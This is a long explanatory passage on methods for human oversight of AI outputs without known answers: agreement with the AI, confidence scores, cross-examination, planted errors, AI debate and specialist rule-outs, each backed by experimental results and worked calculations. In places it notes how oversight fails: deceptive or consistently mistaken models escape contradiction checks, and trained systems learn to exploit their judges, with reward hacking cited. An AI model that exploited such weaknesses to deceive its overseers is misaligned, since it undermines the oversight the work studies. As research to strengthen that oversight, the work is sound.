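An overseer who works out an answer before seeing the AI's can use it as a rough answer key. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, give a formula for how much such a key reveals. Suppose that on two-option questions the overseer is right with probability *a*, the AI is right with probability *b*, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

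agreement rate = *a* · *b* + (1 − *a*) · (1 − *b*)

The table applies the formula to a good AI and a poor one. It also shows how often the overseer would agree with a poor AI whose mistakes overlapped as much as possible with the overseer's.

| Overseer's accuracy | 90% accurate AI, unrelated mistakes | 60% accurate AI, unrelated mistakes | 60% accurate AI, shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 58% | 70% |
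| 70% | 66% | 54% | 90% |
| 50% (guessing) | 50% | 50% | 90% |

If an overseer's mistakes are unrelated to the AIs' mistakes, an overseer who is 90% accurate could tell the good AI from the poor one after about 20 items, with the same error risks as in the earlier sample-size calculations. An overseer who is 70% accurate would need about 100 items. Someone who guesses would agree with each AI half the time and could never tell them apart.

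Shared mistakes make the poor AI look better to everyone. The 70% accurate overseer would agree with it 90% of the time, far more often than with the good AI. The 90% accurate overseer would still agree more with the good AI, but would overrate the poor one. After correcting for their own error rate, they would estimate its accuracy at (0.70 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 75%, when it is really 60%. This is a realistic concern because a language model that learned from the same textbooks as its overseer may well have the same misconceptions.

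Agreement is more informative when there are many possible answers, because two unrelated mistakes rarely match. An overseer who can work out the right dose of a drug half the time would agree with the good AI on about 45% of doses and with the poor one on about 30%.

Pescetelli and Yeung tested whether people use agreement in this way. In their first experiment, 46 participants judged 500 times which of two boxes contained more dots. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71% of the time. After most judgements, one of four virtual advisers gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. Two advisers were 80% accurate and two were 60%. Half the participants heard a tone after each wrong final answer, while the others saw only their overall score at the end of each block.

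Participants rated the accurate advisers as more competent and followed them more. The researchers found no reliable difference between people with and without feedback, but with 23 people in each group, they could easily have missed a moderate one. Within the group without feedback, the accurate advisers clearly had more influence, but their higher ratings could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07).

Participants could hardly have told the advisers apart just by counting agreements. By the formula, they should have agreed with the accurate advisers about 62% of the time and with the others about 54%, and they met each adviser only 100 times. Pescetelli and Yeung think people give more weight to agreement on judgements they feel sure of, which makes sense if their confidence is justified. Someone who is 70% accurate overall might be 90% accurate when sure and 50% accurate when unsure. Agreement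 on the items they were sure of would then be as informative as agreement with a 90% accurate overseer, and agreement on the rest would be uninformative.

The second experiment separated agreement from accuracy. One adviser was 80% accurate but agreed with participants only 60% of the time, and another was 60% accurate but agreed 80% of the time. Without feedback, people rated advisers who agreed with them more often as more competent. Accuracy made no detectable difference to these ratings, though it had a small effect on whose advice people followed. With feedback, accuracy mattered most, but people still rated advisers who agreed with them somewhat higher than their accuracy justified.

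Pescetelli and Yeung build on work by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) and others on how people combine advice with their own opinions. Psychologists have often found that people discount advice that is far from what they already think. That can't fully explain the second experiment, in which people formed a view of the advisers themselves and gave less weight to those who often disagreed with them, even when those advisers agreed.

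In a third experiment, all the advisers were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often, but on different items. Without feedback, people gave the highest ratings to the adviser who tended to agree with them when they were already confident. With feedback, they preferred the adviser who tended to agree when they were unsure and disagree when they were confident. That adviser's opinions were more useful because they overlapped less with the participants' own. Some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance, but the reversal between the two groups was statistically significant.

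### Agreement with an AI

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found the same habit in people working with an AI. They asked 301 online workers to predict whether speed daters would want to meet again. Workers made their own prediction, saw the AI's and could then change their answer. The first 20 cases were ones most people felt confident about. Depending on the group, the AI agreed with the majority on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, but it was right on 70% of them in every group. All groups then saw the same AI predictions on ten harder cases.

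Workers who had seen the AI agree with them more often followed it more on the harder cases, whether it was right or wrong. They also thought it more accurate, competent and reliable. Lu and Yin designed the experiment so that agreement would not indicate accuracy, so the result can't show how well judging an AI by agreement works in ordinary conditions. It does show how this habit can lead people to rely on the wrong AI. Most people were wrong on six of the first 20 cases, and the AI that always agreed with the majority made the same six mistakes. Workers relied least on the AI that agreed only 40% of the time, although it could have corrected them most often. It was right on all six of those cases, and its own mistakes fell on cases that most people got right.

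In a second experiment, the researchers told 466 other workers how accurate the AI had been on the first 20 cases, which was either 50% or 80%. Workers then relied more on the more accurate AI, and earlier agreement no longer had a clear effect. If anything, people relied slightly less on the 80% accurate AI when it had often agreed with them. Lu and Yin suggest that people who had often disagreed with an accurate AI began to doubt their own ability. This fits the account in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), in which people weigh their confidence in the system against their confidence in themselves.

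A third experiment varied how sure people felt when they agreed or disagreed with the AI. Confident disagreement reduced reliance only among people who had also agreed with the AI on cases they felt sure about. This finding is less secure than the others. The groups differed in how often they agreed with the AI, so the researchers dropped about a quarter of the participants, those who had agreed on more than eight of the 12 opening cases. Because this excluded people based on their behaviour during the experiment, the remaining groups were no longer strictly random.

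### The AI's stated confidence

People can read a confidence score without expertise, so it appeals to overseers who can't judge the answer themselves. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested what happens when the score is misleading. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants chose an answer, saw a simulated AI's suggestion with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles.

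The AI's confidence was helpful on eight puzzles, meaning it was high for a right suggestion or low for a wrong one. It was misleading on seven, meaning the reverse, and medium on five. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with helpful confidence and by 2 points on those with misleading confidence. They tended to accept wrong suggestions that came with high confidence, and to keep their own wrong answers when the right suggestion came with low confidence.

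Fregosi and colleagues describe the first kind of score as well calibrated and the second as miscalibrated, but they apply those terms to single answers from one AI. Calibration normally describes a whole set of scores. A perfectly calibrated system is wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, and this study would count each of those wrong answers as miscalibrated. The results therefore show how much people follow a confidence label, and don't compare a well-calibrated system with a badly calibrated one. The two sets also contained different puzzles, in the same order for everyone, so some of the gap may come from one set being harder.

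Accepting every confident suggestion and rejecting every unconfident one would have led to the right choice on eight of the 15 puzzles with high or low confidence, about as often as tossing a coin, but people followed the labels anyway. The researchers suggest that participants partly sensed the problem, because they rated the AI's help as slightly more useful when the confidence was helpful (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). But participants also rated confident suggestions much higher than unconfident ones (2.48 against 1.87), so the small difference could simply reflect a larger share of confident suggestions among the puzzles where confidence was helpful.

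People treat human advisers in much the same way. *Trust is a two way street* describes a "confidence heuristic", in which people take an adviser's confidence as a sign of accuracy, even though the two are weakly related at best and even when advisers exaggerate to gain influence. People may also judge an AI's confidence by cues that have little to do with it. HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap* reports an experiment in which participants thought AI agents were more confident when they answered quickly, whether or not this was justified.

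An overseer can't tell from an AI's confidence score alone whether the score is reliable. In the dots experiment by Li and Steyvers, people could learn that a score was reversed only through feedback. Once someone has checked a confidence score against known answers for the same kind of work, it can replace feedback on each item. An unchecked score may do more harm than having no score.

### Questioning the AI

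A careful overseer can also cross-examine the AI. To test whether this works, researchers need people who can't answer the questions on their own and a reliable way to score their answers. Bowman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, used a design called "sandwiching", in which non-experts work with a model that knows more than they do, on questions that experts can settle. The experts' answers stay hidden until the end, so the participants must oversee the model without ground truth.

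Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked with a model did better than either people or the model alone, on factual exam questions and on questions about long stories. They thought tactics such as cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts had helped. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the transcripts and doubted this explanation for the factual questions. Participants who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

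Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers and the model is right 75% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they would score

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 82.5%

That is 7.5 points better than the model, although the person hasn't found a flaw in anything it wrote. The method helps less as models improve. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the gain shrinks to 1.5 points.

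The message counts don't prove that people used this method. People ask more about hard questions and also get more of them wrong, so the same pattern could appear even if questioning helped. On the story questions, the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy. Participants had only five minutes and couldn't read a whole story, so they would seldom have known the answer already.

Recchia and colleagues ran a more direct test with 192 people recruited online, using questions that few of them could answer. Each person got four two-option questions, one each on medicine, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. They gave an initial answer, questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and then answered again. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always right, and passed on the tactics that Bowman and colleagues had thought helpful. The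 model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers tested it directly beforehand.

Questioning the model raised people's accuracy from about 55% to 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting the model's original answers. On average, they moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong. The average shift would take someone who was 50% sure of the model's answer to 69% if that answer was wrong and 82% if it was right.

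Each participant had one question on which the model's original answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 got that question right. This catch rate of 37.5% is below the 50% expected from a coin toss. The overall accuracy implies that participants also rejected about 18% of the model's right answers, which gives a *d′* of about 0.6. They had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but mostly deferred to the model.

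The transcripts show that in 20 of the 72 cases, the model switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. In 12 others, the participant had misread the scale, broken the rules, known the answer already or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, participants noticed that the model contradicted itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. Looking for contradictions worked on a model from 2023 that often gave inconsistent answers. It would work less well on a model that made the same mistake every time or was deceptive.

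Half the participants had also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before they began. They scored 73% overall, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But they were clearly more accurate on questions where the model's original answer was wrong, and they did not seem to make more mistakes where it was right, so the arguments may have helped them judge the content. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and their planned test of whether the arguments helped people distinguish right from wrong answers showed no effect.

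### Searching the web

A web search gives an overseer evidence from outside the model. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to work through 48 questions each on surgery, law and Lojban over several weeks. The freelancers first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and revised their estimate. After searching the web without AI for about 20 minutes, they gave a final estimate. Half of them also saw six questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research.

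The freelancers were 74% accurate without the research questions and 73% with them, so after hours of searching they were about as accurate as if they had accepted every answer. Experts reviewed the guidance for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

The searches also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. This happened even in a later group that could earn a $15 bonus for nearly every correct answer. The conference version, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), quotes some of the freelancers' reasons. One freelancer had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and so concluded that the AI must be right.

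Finding nothing against an answer is a reason to believe it slightly more, but only as far as a search would have exposed a mistake. Suppose a search exposes 30% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. After an unsuccessful search, the chance that a 75% accurate AI is right rises to

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.70) = 81%

An ideal reasoner's confidence would therefore rise after most searches on wrong answers, because most failed to expose the error. But it would drop to zero for the 30% of wrong answers that the search exposed, so average confidence in wrong answers would fall from 75% to 57%. The freelancers' average rose instead, so they either gave too much weight to finding nothing or found material that supported the mistake.

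Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. That is plausible, but the web may mislead non-experts on these questions whatever they believe at the start, and the design can't rule this out. A better test would randomly assign people to search before or after they see the AI's answer.

The closest thing to such a comparison is a separate group of ten people who searched the web without GPT-4's help. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied far more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers, and two scored 50% and 58%. Seeing GPT-4's answers may have moved the scores of both weak and strong searchers closer to GPT-4's accuracy. However, the researchers didn't assign people to this group at random, and ten people are too few to be sure.

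### Who can manage without feedback

These results suggest that the order of work matters. The freelancers who saw GPT-4's answer first were about as accurate as it was and gained little from their own research. If people search first and then compare their answers with the AI's, they can use agreement to judge which answers to trust. The table shows what would happen with a 75% accurate AI on two-option questions if the overseer's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's.

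| Overseer's own accuracy | How often both agree | Accuracy when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 55% (non-expert, unaided) | 53% | 79% |
| 73% (non-expert after a web search) | 62% | 89% |
| 90% (expert) | 70% | 96% |

If the non-expert searches first, the answers they and the AI agree on would be 89% accurate, and they could pass the other 38% of questions to an expert. The unaided non-expert gains almost nothing from checking for agreement, since the AI's answers are already 75% accurate. Poor judges also had trouble telling good advisers from bad ones in computer simulations by Pescetelli and Yeung. In the simulations without feedback, people with the same biases came to trust one another and distrust everyone else. If an AI shares its overseers' biases, the whole team could become confident in it because of those biases.

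Working alone first may also help overseers keep noticing when they are unsure, so that they can use that uncertainty to decide which agreements count. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment in which people admitted not knowing an answer 44% of the time without AI advice, but only 3% of the time when they could get it. Their accuracy fell from 27% to 9%. When people with access to AI advice were paid for good answers, they still admitted not knowing only 8% of the time, and their accuracy rose only to 16%.

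A specialist who answers independently can therefore learn a lot about an AI without feedback, provided the two don't share the same misconceptions. Non-experts who can't check the content need someone else to check at least a sample of the outputs. They may not need feedback on each answer to decide how much to trust the AI overall. In Lu and Yin's second experiment, a single accuracy figure was enough to make people rely more on the better AI, though they couldn't use it to identify which answers were wrong.

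## Oversight methods for tasks without known answers

Some AI outputs, such as a forecast of which borrowers will default or a legal argument that no court has heard, reach a reviewer before anyone can say whether they are right. To train or test reviewers on such work, an organisation has to get ground truth from somewhere else. It can use easier tasks, mistakes it plants itself, outcomes that arrive months later or records of past failures. It can also have a second AI argue against the first, or ask specialists to settle one part of a question. It can still use other measures, such as sending people only the hard cases or showing them evidence without the AI's verdict, as Google DeepMind did with its fact-checkers.

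### Training on tasks with known answers

An organisation can train reviewers with feedback on tasks that experts can check, then move them to similar tasks that nobody can check yet. For instance, people who will review untested legal arguments might practise on points of law that courts have already settled. The feedback should identify the mistakes in a solution as well as give the right answer, because a reviewer who learns only that a solution was wrong may never find out why.

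In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) built five datasets of worked solutions and arguments, some sound and some flawed, with expert notes on the flaws.

| Dataset | Subject | Usable samples | Source of the material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | Medicine | 222 | AI solutions to adversarially selected exam questions |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Science | 382 | Flawed solutions written by experts |
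| Modified TheoremQA | Mathematics | 190 | Correct and flawed solutions written by AI |
| Python650 | Programming | 1,266 | AI arguments for and against proposed programs |
| CELS | Law, surgery and Lojban | 372 | AI solutions with an expert verdict on each sentence |

A dependable answer key takes a lot of work to make, even for questions with known answers. The experts rejected 221 of the 2,653 samples as unreliable, including 72 of the 192 on Lojban.

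The notes let a trainer check whether someone has found the real mistake. If half the law solutions are flawed, a person who guesses will classify about half of them correctly. But the solutions average 13 sentences, so a person who guesses which sentence is wrong will be right only about 8% of the time. Python650 also includes arguments that reach the right verdict on a program but misidentify its fault, and a reviewer who endorses one of these has not understood the problem.

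Recchia and colleagues tested only AI models on this material, so their results don't show how much a human reviewer would learn from it. There is also no direct evidence that people who learn to catch one kind of AI error get better at catching another, but the baggage-screening experiments suggest that training should mix many kinds of error.

The datasets could be used in a transfer test like the one proposed earlier, with people training on medicine, mathematics and code before judging the law solutions. A good result would be encouraging, but experts found all the errors in these datasets. In work that can't be checked, the dangerous errors may be ones that experts would miss too. Recchia and colleagues also focused on errors serious enough to make the final answer wrong, so the datasets offer little practice with smaller ones.

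### Planting known errors

Reviewers can also get feedback during real work if someone inserts known mistakes among the real outputs. Airports do this with threat-image projection. The screening software occasionally adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. After the screener responds or fails to respond, the software reveals that it added the picture.

This gives screeners feedback and makes threats less rare. People miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Much of the effect occurs because people need stronger evidence before they object, and they may also stop looking sooner.

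Signal detection theory shows why a higher threshold can seem sensible. If *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, the threshold that produces the fewest mistakes in total is

*c* = log((1 − *p*) / *p*) / *d′*

Reviewer A in the earlier scoring example had a *d′* of 1.68. The table shows what would happen if this reviewer cared only about total accuracy.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Best threshold (*c*) | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
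|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 80% | 20% |
| 11% | 1.25 | 34% | 2% |
| 2% | 2.32 | 7% | 0.1% |

At a 2% error rate, the most accurate policy for this reviewer is to let nearly every error through. Most organisations would rather accept more false alarms, because a missed error usually harms them more than a false alarm.

Suppose a reviewer judges 100 real outputs a week, of which about 2 are wrong, and a manager adds 10 planted errors. Now 12 of the 110 outputs are wrong, or 11%. After four weeks the reviewer has caught 24 of 40 planted errors, a catch rate of 60%. The standard error is

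√(0.60 × 0.40 / 40) = 0.077

If a reviewer catches 60% of planted errors in a month, at 10 errors a week, the 95% margin is about 15 points, so the true catch rate is probably between 45% and 75%. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 370 planted errors, or 37 weeks at this pace. A monthly score can reveal that a reviewer misses nearly everything, but it can't reliably show an improvement from 60% to 75%.

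The manager can use the catch rate to estimate how many real errors got through. If the reviewer also caught 5 real errors in those four weeks, the total was probably about 5 / 0.60, or 8, so about 3 got through. This estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. If the reviewer catches only 30% of real errors, there were about 17, and 12 of them got through.

The teaching-video experiment in *EduPanel* shows how much the choice of planted errors matters. Twelve experts with teaching experience rated 12 videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's ratings, said how much they agreed with each one, and could revise their own. The researchers had warned them that the AI could be wrong, but had not told them that some of the errors were planted.

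The experts' 44% catch rate is an average over errors of different sizes. They caught 29% of planted ratings that were two points away from the AI's original on the five-point scale, 41% of those three points away, and 55% of those four points away. A company could therefore nearly double its reviewers' apparent catch rate by planting more obvious mistakes.

The experts rarely revised their own ratings after seeing an error planted in the AI's version. They had rated each video before seeing that version, so an expert whose first rating was sound was right to keep it. But in jobs where the AI's output is used unless someone objects, doing nothing would let the error through.

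Real errors may well have been harder to catch than the planted ones. The researchers discarded any planted error that an expert would have needed outside knowledge to recognise. One video contained a real mistake of that kind, placing DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI detected it, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct. The experts received no feedback on the planted errors, so the experiment measures how well they detect errors, not whether they would learn from being corrected.

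The safest source of planted errors is the system's own past mistakes, once experts have confirmed them. Before using errors from any other source, a manager could mix them with genuine mistakes and ask reviewers which are which. If reviewers can tell, they may be learning to spot planted errors rather than genuine ones.

Planted errors also give reviewers selective feedback. Reviewers learn about every planted error they miss, but they may never learn whether the real outputs they flagged were wrong. Adding outputs that experts have confirmed as correct would also show reviewers their false alarms.

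### Buying the truth for a sample, or waiting for it

An organisation that can't afford to establish the truth for every output may be able to pay for some. Suppose a reviewer judges 1,000 outputs and flags 60. Experts check all 60 and find that 24 really are wrong. They also check a random tenth of the 940 accepted outputs and find 2 errors among 94. Each of those represents about ten outputs, so the reviewer probably missed about 20 errors, which gives an estimated catch rate of

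24 / (24 + 20) = 55%

The estimate is very rough because it depends on only two observed misses. The number of missed errors could plausibly be anything from 2 to about 70, so the catch rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%. The experts made 154 checks to get this estimate. Planting 154 errors would have measured the catch rate to within about 8 points, but only for planted errors. The random sample includes the system's real mistakes, some of which nobody may have thought to plant.

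Sometimes the correct answer becomes known later without anyone paying to find it. A bank, for example, eventually learns which borrowers defaulted, but it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Its reviewers can therefore discover bad approvals but not bad rejections. Approving a small random share of borderline applications would provide that missing information, though some of those loans would default.

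The bank can also avoid the delay by removing the outcome from an old file and giving the case to a reviewer who hasn't seen it. The reviewer judges the AI's forecast and then immediately learns what happened. With an archive of such cases, new staff can work through years of outcomes in a few days.

An archive of old forecasts is useful only while the current system makes the same kinds of error as the one that produced them. The cases also have to leave out later information that would give away the answer. Reviewers who write down their reasons when they first judge a case can later compare them with the outcome without relying on memory. In most experiments on AI feedback, people saw the answer within seconds, so the results give little guidance on how much people learn when the answer comes months later.

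### Telling reviewers where the system is weak

An organisation can tell reviewers about an AI's weaknesses in advance instead of leaving them to discover these from feedback. *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments. Participants had AI support in a task where they kept adjusting a system as conditions changed. Some had learned about a specific weakness of the AI and others had not.

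Participants who were told about the AI's weakness performed better, especially when the AI made an error. Knowing about the weakness did not affect their trust in the AI once they had used it. Rieger and colleagues therefore provide some of the more encouraging evidence that people can get better at handling an AI's errors without becoming more suspicious of everything it does. But they told participants about a real weakness, so the experiments don't show how people would cope with one that nobody had found.

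A less specific lesson worked less well. In *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), 234 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. An AI gave its own verdict and highlighted the words that had influenced it most. Participants judged ten reviews, practised on eight, and then judged ten more.

Three of the four groups spent the practice stage "debugging" the AI, which the researchers hoped would teach people when to rely on it. They corrected the AI's highlights, judged whether its verdict was right and then saw what they had missed. The fourth group judged the same eight reviews without feedback. Accuracy in the debugging groups fell from 67% to 63%. When people in these groups initially disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 34% of the time before debugging and 28% of the time after.

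The AI was right on eight of every ten reviews in the main task, so someone who always followed it would have scored 80%. It was right on only four of the eight practice reviews, because the researchers wanted to show its strengths and weaknesses equally, and this made the practice stage a poor guide to its overall accuracy. Participants already thought the AI was right only about six times in ten, and debugging did not correct this underestimate.

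The debugging may not have caused the drop in accuracy. When He and colleagues compared how much all four groups had changed, including the one that didn't debug, they found no significant differences. Tiredness could partly explain the drop, since sessions averaged about 51 minutes. Still, eight graded examples and a general lesson about unreliable highlights did not make people noticeably better at using the AI in this experiment.

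Teaching a known weakness can also draw attention away from other errors. Suppose reviewers catch 40% of all errors before training. After training, they catch 80% of the errors that fit the known weakness but only 20% of the rest. If the known weakness accounts for 60% of errors, the overall catch rate rises to 56%. If it accounts for only 20%, the rate falls to 32%. In this example, training helps only if the known weakness causes more than a third of all errors. To estimate that share, the organisation needs a random sample of graded outputs, and a new one whenever the system changes.

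### Debate between two advisers

In debate, two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers and look for errors in each other's arguments. A person who knows less than either system decides which is right. The proposal relies on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested debate with people in place of AI systems. They recruited 19 people, mostly university debaters, to take turns debating and judging. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they had not read. The debaters had the full text and could quote short passages. For comparison, some judges instead questioned a single adviser, or "consultant", who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

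Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultations (*p* = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultations. Debate had no advantage when GPT-4 did the arguing, partly because the model was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were then right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultations.

Debate's advantage over human consultants may come from showing judges two arguments instead of one. Dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time. If half the consultants were dishonest, the 74% overall accuracy implies that judges wrongly rejected about 12% of honest ones. These error rates give a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 1.43. A person with that sensitivity who compares a true argument and a false one side by side should choose correctly about 84% of the time, which matches judges' accuracy in debates.

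The calculation is rough because it treats the two arguments as independent and leaves out the rebuttals. But it suggests that debate can raise accuracy even if judges get no better at assessing either argument. Researchers could measure how much the rebuttals add by comparing debate with a setup in which two advisers never see each other's arguments.

#### Whether judges improve with experience

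Michael and colleagues showed judges the right answer after every debate to help them correct their strategy, but warn that such feedback may not be available when people use debate to oversee real AI systems. The team also held regular group discussions of debates that had gone wrong, once everyone had finished with the stories involved. The 84% therefore comes from judges who had received a good deal of coaching.

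It isn't clear how much the coaching helped. The researchers report each condition's average for the whole period, from February to August 2023, and don't compare judges' early debates with their later ones. With 154 debates among 19 people, the average judge heard about eight, too few to show convincingly whether that judge improved. The consultations began in June, when many judges already had months of practice with debates. Any general skill they had gained would have improved their results in consultations, while skill specific to judging debates would have improved their results in debates.

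Training could help judges avoid some of these mistakes. In 38% of the debates they got wrong, judges had overlooked a clear argument from the honest side. In 25%, they had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. Requiring a second round would prevent that without any training. In 46%, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, which training judges would not fix. These categories overlap because a debate could go wrong in several ways.

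Judges were also overconfident. Their score for each session was

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05 · *t*

where *p* is the probability they gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times they asked for another round. Someone who says 50% at once and stops scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates but between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three conditions. In those conditions they would have scored better by admitting ignorance from the start, even though they were right at least 74% of the time, because a confident mistake costs so much. A judge who gives the right answer only a 10% chance scores −3.3 before any charge for extra rounds.

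#### Newer experiments with people

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on factual claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people have strong opinions. Sixty-eight people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on the disease, judged the claims. GPT-4o, with access to relevant sources, acted as the debaters and consultants. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultation.

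Judges rejected the consultant's answer only 37% of the time when it was wrong and 16% of the time when it was right, so their *d′* was about 0.7. With that sensitivity, choosing between two opposing arguments should give about 68% accuracy, close to the 70.1% they achieved in debates, so comparing two arguments could again explain most of the benefit. For sceptical judges, the advantage of debate over consultation was small enough to be due to chance. Judges completed about nine debates each, but the main results average over all of them, so they don't show whether people improved.

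The most recent experiments gave people no opportunity to improve with practice. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for several versions of a task about little-known developments in science and technology. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 served as debater and consultant. In the basic version, each person in the debate group chose between two statements, read one debate about them and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028). In the consultation group, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

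These figures are weaker evidence for debate than they seem. The debate group started below chance, so its score would have risen by about nine points if everyone had simply guessed at random at the end. Judging by the percentages, the group had about 92 people, which is too few to distinguish 57.6% from chance with confidence. The final nine-point gap between the two groups is only slightly larger than its standard error.

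Carro and colleagues also tested whether people could apply what they learned from a debate to a related question. After a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft, for example, a judge might be asked about an accident involving one. Accuracy on the new questions was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% before the debate, but the result wasn't significantly better than chance. The researchers suggest that the benefit transfers, because accuracy was about the same as on questions the debate had covered. But the groups were small, so the true difference between the two kinds of question could be more than ten points in either direction.

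Combining several people's votes and weighting them by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Further discussion among the judges made no clear difference. An organisation that uses debate could therefore have several people judge separately, without meeting to discuss their decisions.

#### Stronger debaters

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), 12 of the 16 judges who answered a survey found debates easier to judge than consultations, and 13 said they relied mostly on quotations. Relying on quotations is sensible when the software verifies them, as it did in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, but it will help less on questions that no source text can settle.

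It is uncertain whether debate will keep working as AI systems improve. Recchia and colleagues' paper on confirmation bias describes earlier experiments in which judges agreed more with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. In debate, an equally strong opponent should limit that problem. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best, though success fell in all four as the overseen system grew stronger.

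Training adds another risk, because a system that learns from a judge's decisions can also learn the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the verdicts of AI judges became less reliable as training went on. An extra round of rebuttal partly made up for a weaker judge. People who judge the same debaters for months may face a similar problem, and without known answers they would have no way to notice it.

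### Asking specialists what they can rule out

For some questions, no single expert knows the answer, but many experts can rule out some wrong answers. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness isn't a heart condition without knowing what it is. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to estimate an AI's accuracy from such judgements.

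Suppose each question has *K* possible answers and each answer belongs to a different specialty. For every question, an organiser picks one specialist at random and asks whether the answer lies in their field. If it does, the organiser knows the correct answer. If it doesn't, the specialist has ruled out one option, and the organiser checks whether the AI chose it.

An AI that is right will never have chosen an option that a reliable specialist rules out. An AI that is wrong will have chosen it with probability 1 / (*K* − 1), because the specialist is equally likely to rule out any of the wrong options. If *q* is the share of questions on which the AI avoided the ruled-out option, its accuracy *A* is therefore

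*A* = (*K* − 1) · *q* − (*K* − 2)

With four options, an AI that avoids the ruled-out answer 93% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.93 − 2 = 79%.

Ruling out one option gives less information than knowing the answer, so the organiser needs more judgements. Matching the precision of a given number of full answers takes 1 + (*K* − 2) / *A* times as many ruled-out options, where *K* is the number of options per question and *A* is the AI's accuracy. This factor is 3.5 for an AI that is 80% accurate on questions with four options, and 71 for an AI that is 20% accurate on questions with 16 options.

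Yin and colleagues tested the formula on existing question sets by treating the answers as unknown. The AI answered 78.0% of one broad set of exam questions correctly. Estimates from 300 ruled-out options averaged 77.0%, but they varied far more between runs than estimates from 300 full answers (a standard deviation of 12.5 points compared with 1.7). Combining a few full answers with many ruled-out options gave steadier results. An organisation that can get full answers for only a small sample could add ruled-out options in the same way to improve its estimate.

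The researchers generated the ruled-out options from the answer key, so their data didn't include the mistakes real specialists might make. The formula magnifies such mistakes. Suppose there are four options and specialists wrongly reject 10% of the cases that belong to their field. About 3% of the ruled-out options would then be the right answer, and an AI that was 80% accurate would appear 73% accurate.

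Random assignment is also inefficient for reviewing one system's answers. If the AI diagnoses a heart condition, the cardiologist is the obvious person to ask, because their yes or no settles whether the diagnosis is right. Random assignment makes more sense when an organisation wants to compare many systems, because it can reuse the same judgements for each of them. The specialists also don't need to see the AI's answer, so it can't influence them.

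The method requires questions whose possible answers form a fixed list that divides neatly between fields. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems would fit, such as a software fault that engineers could trace by ruling out their own components. The method mainly produces an accuracy figure, which overseers can use to judge how far to trust the system in general. They can learn from an individual error only when a specialist rules out the AI's answer or confirms a different one.

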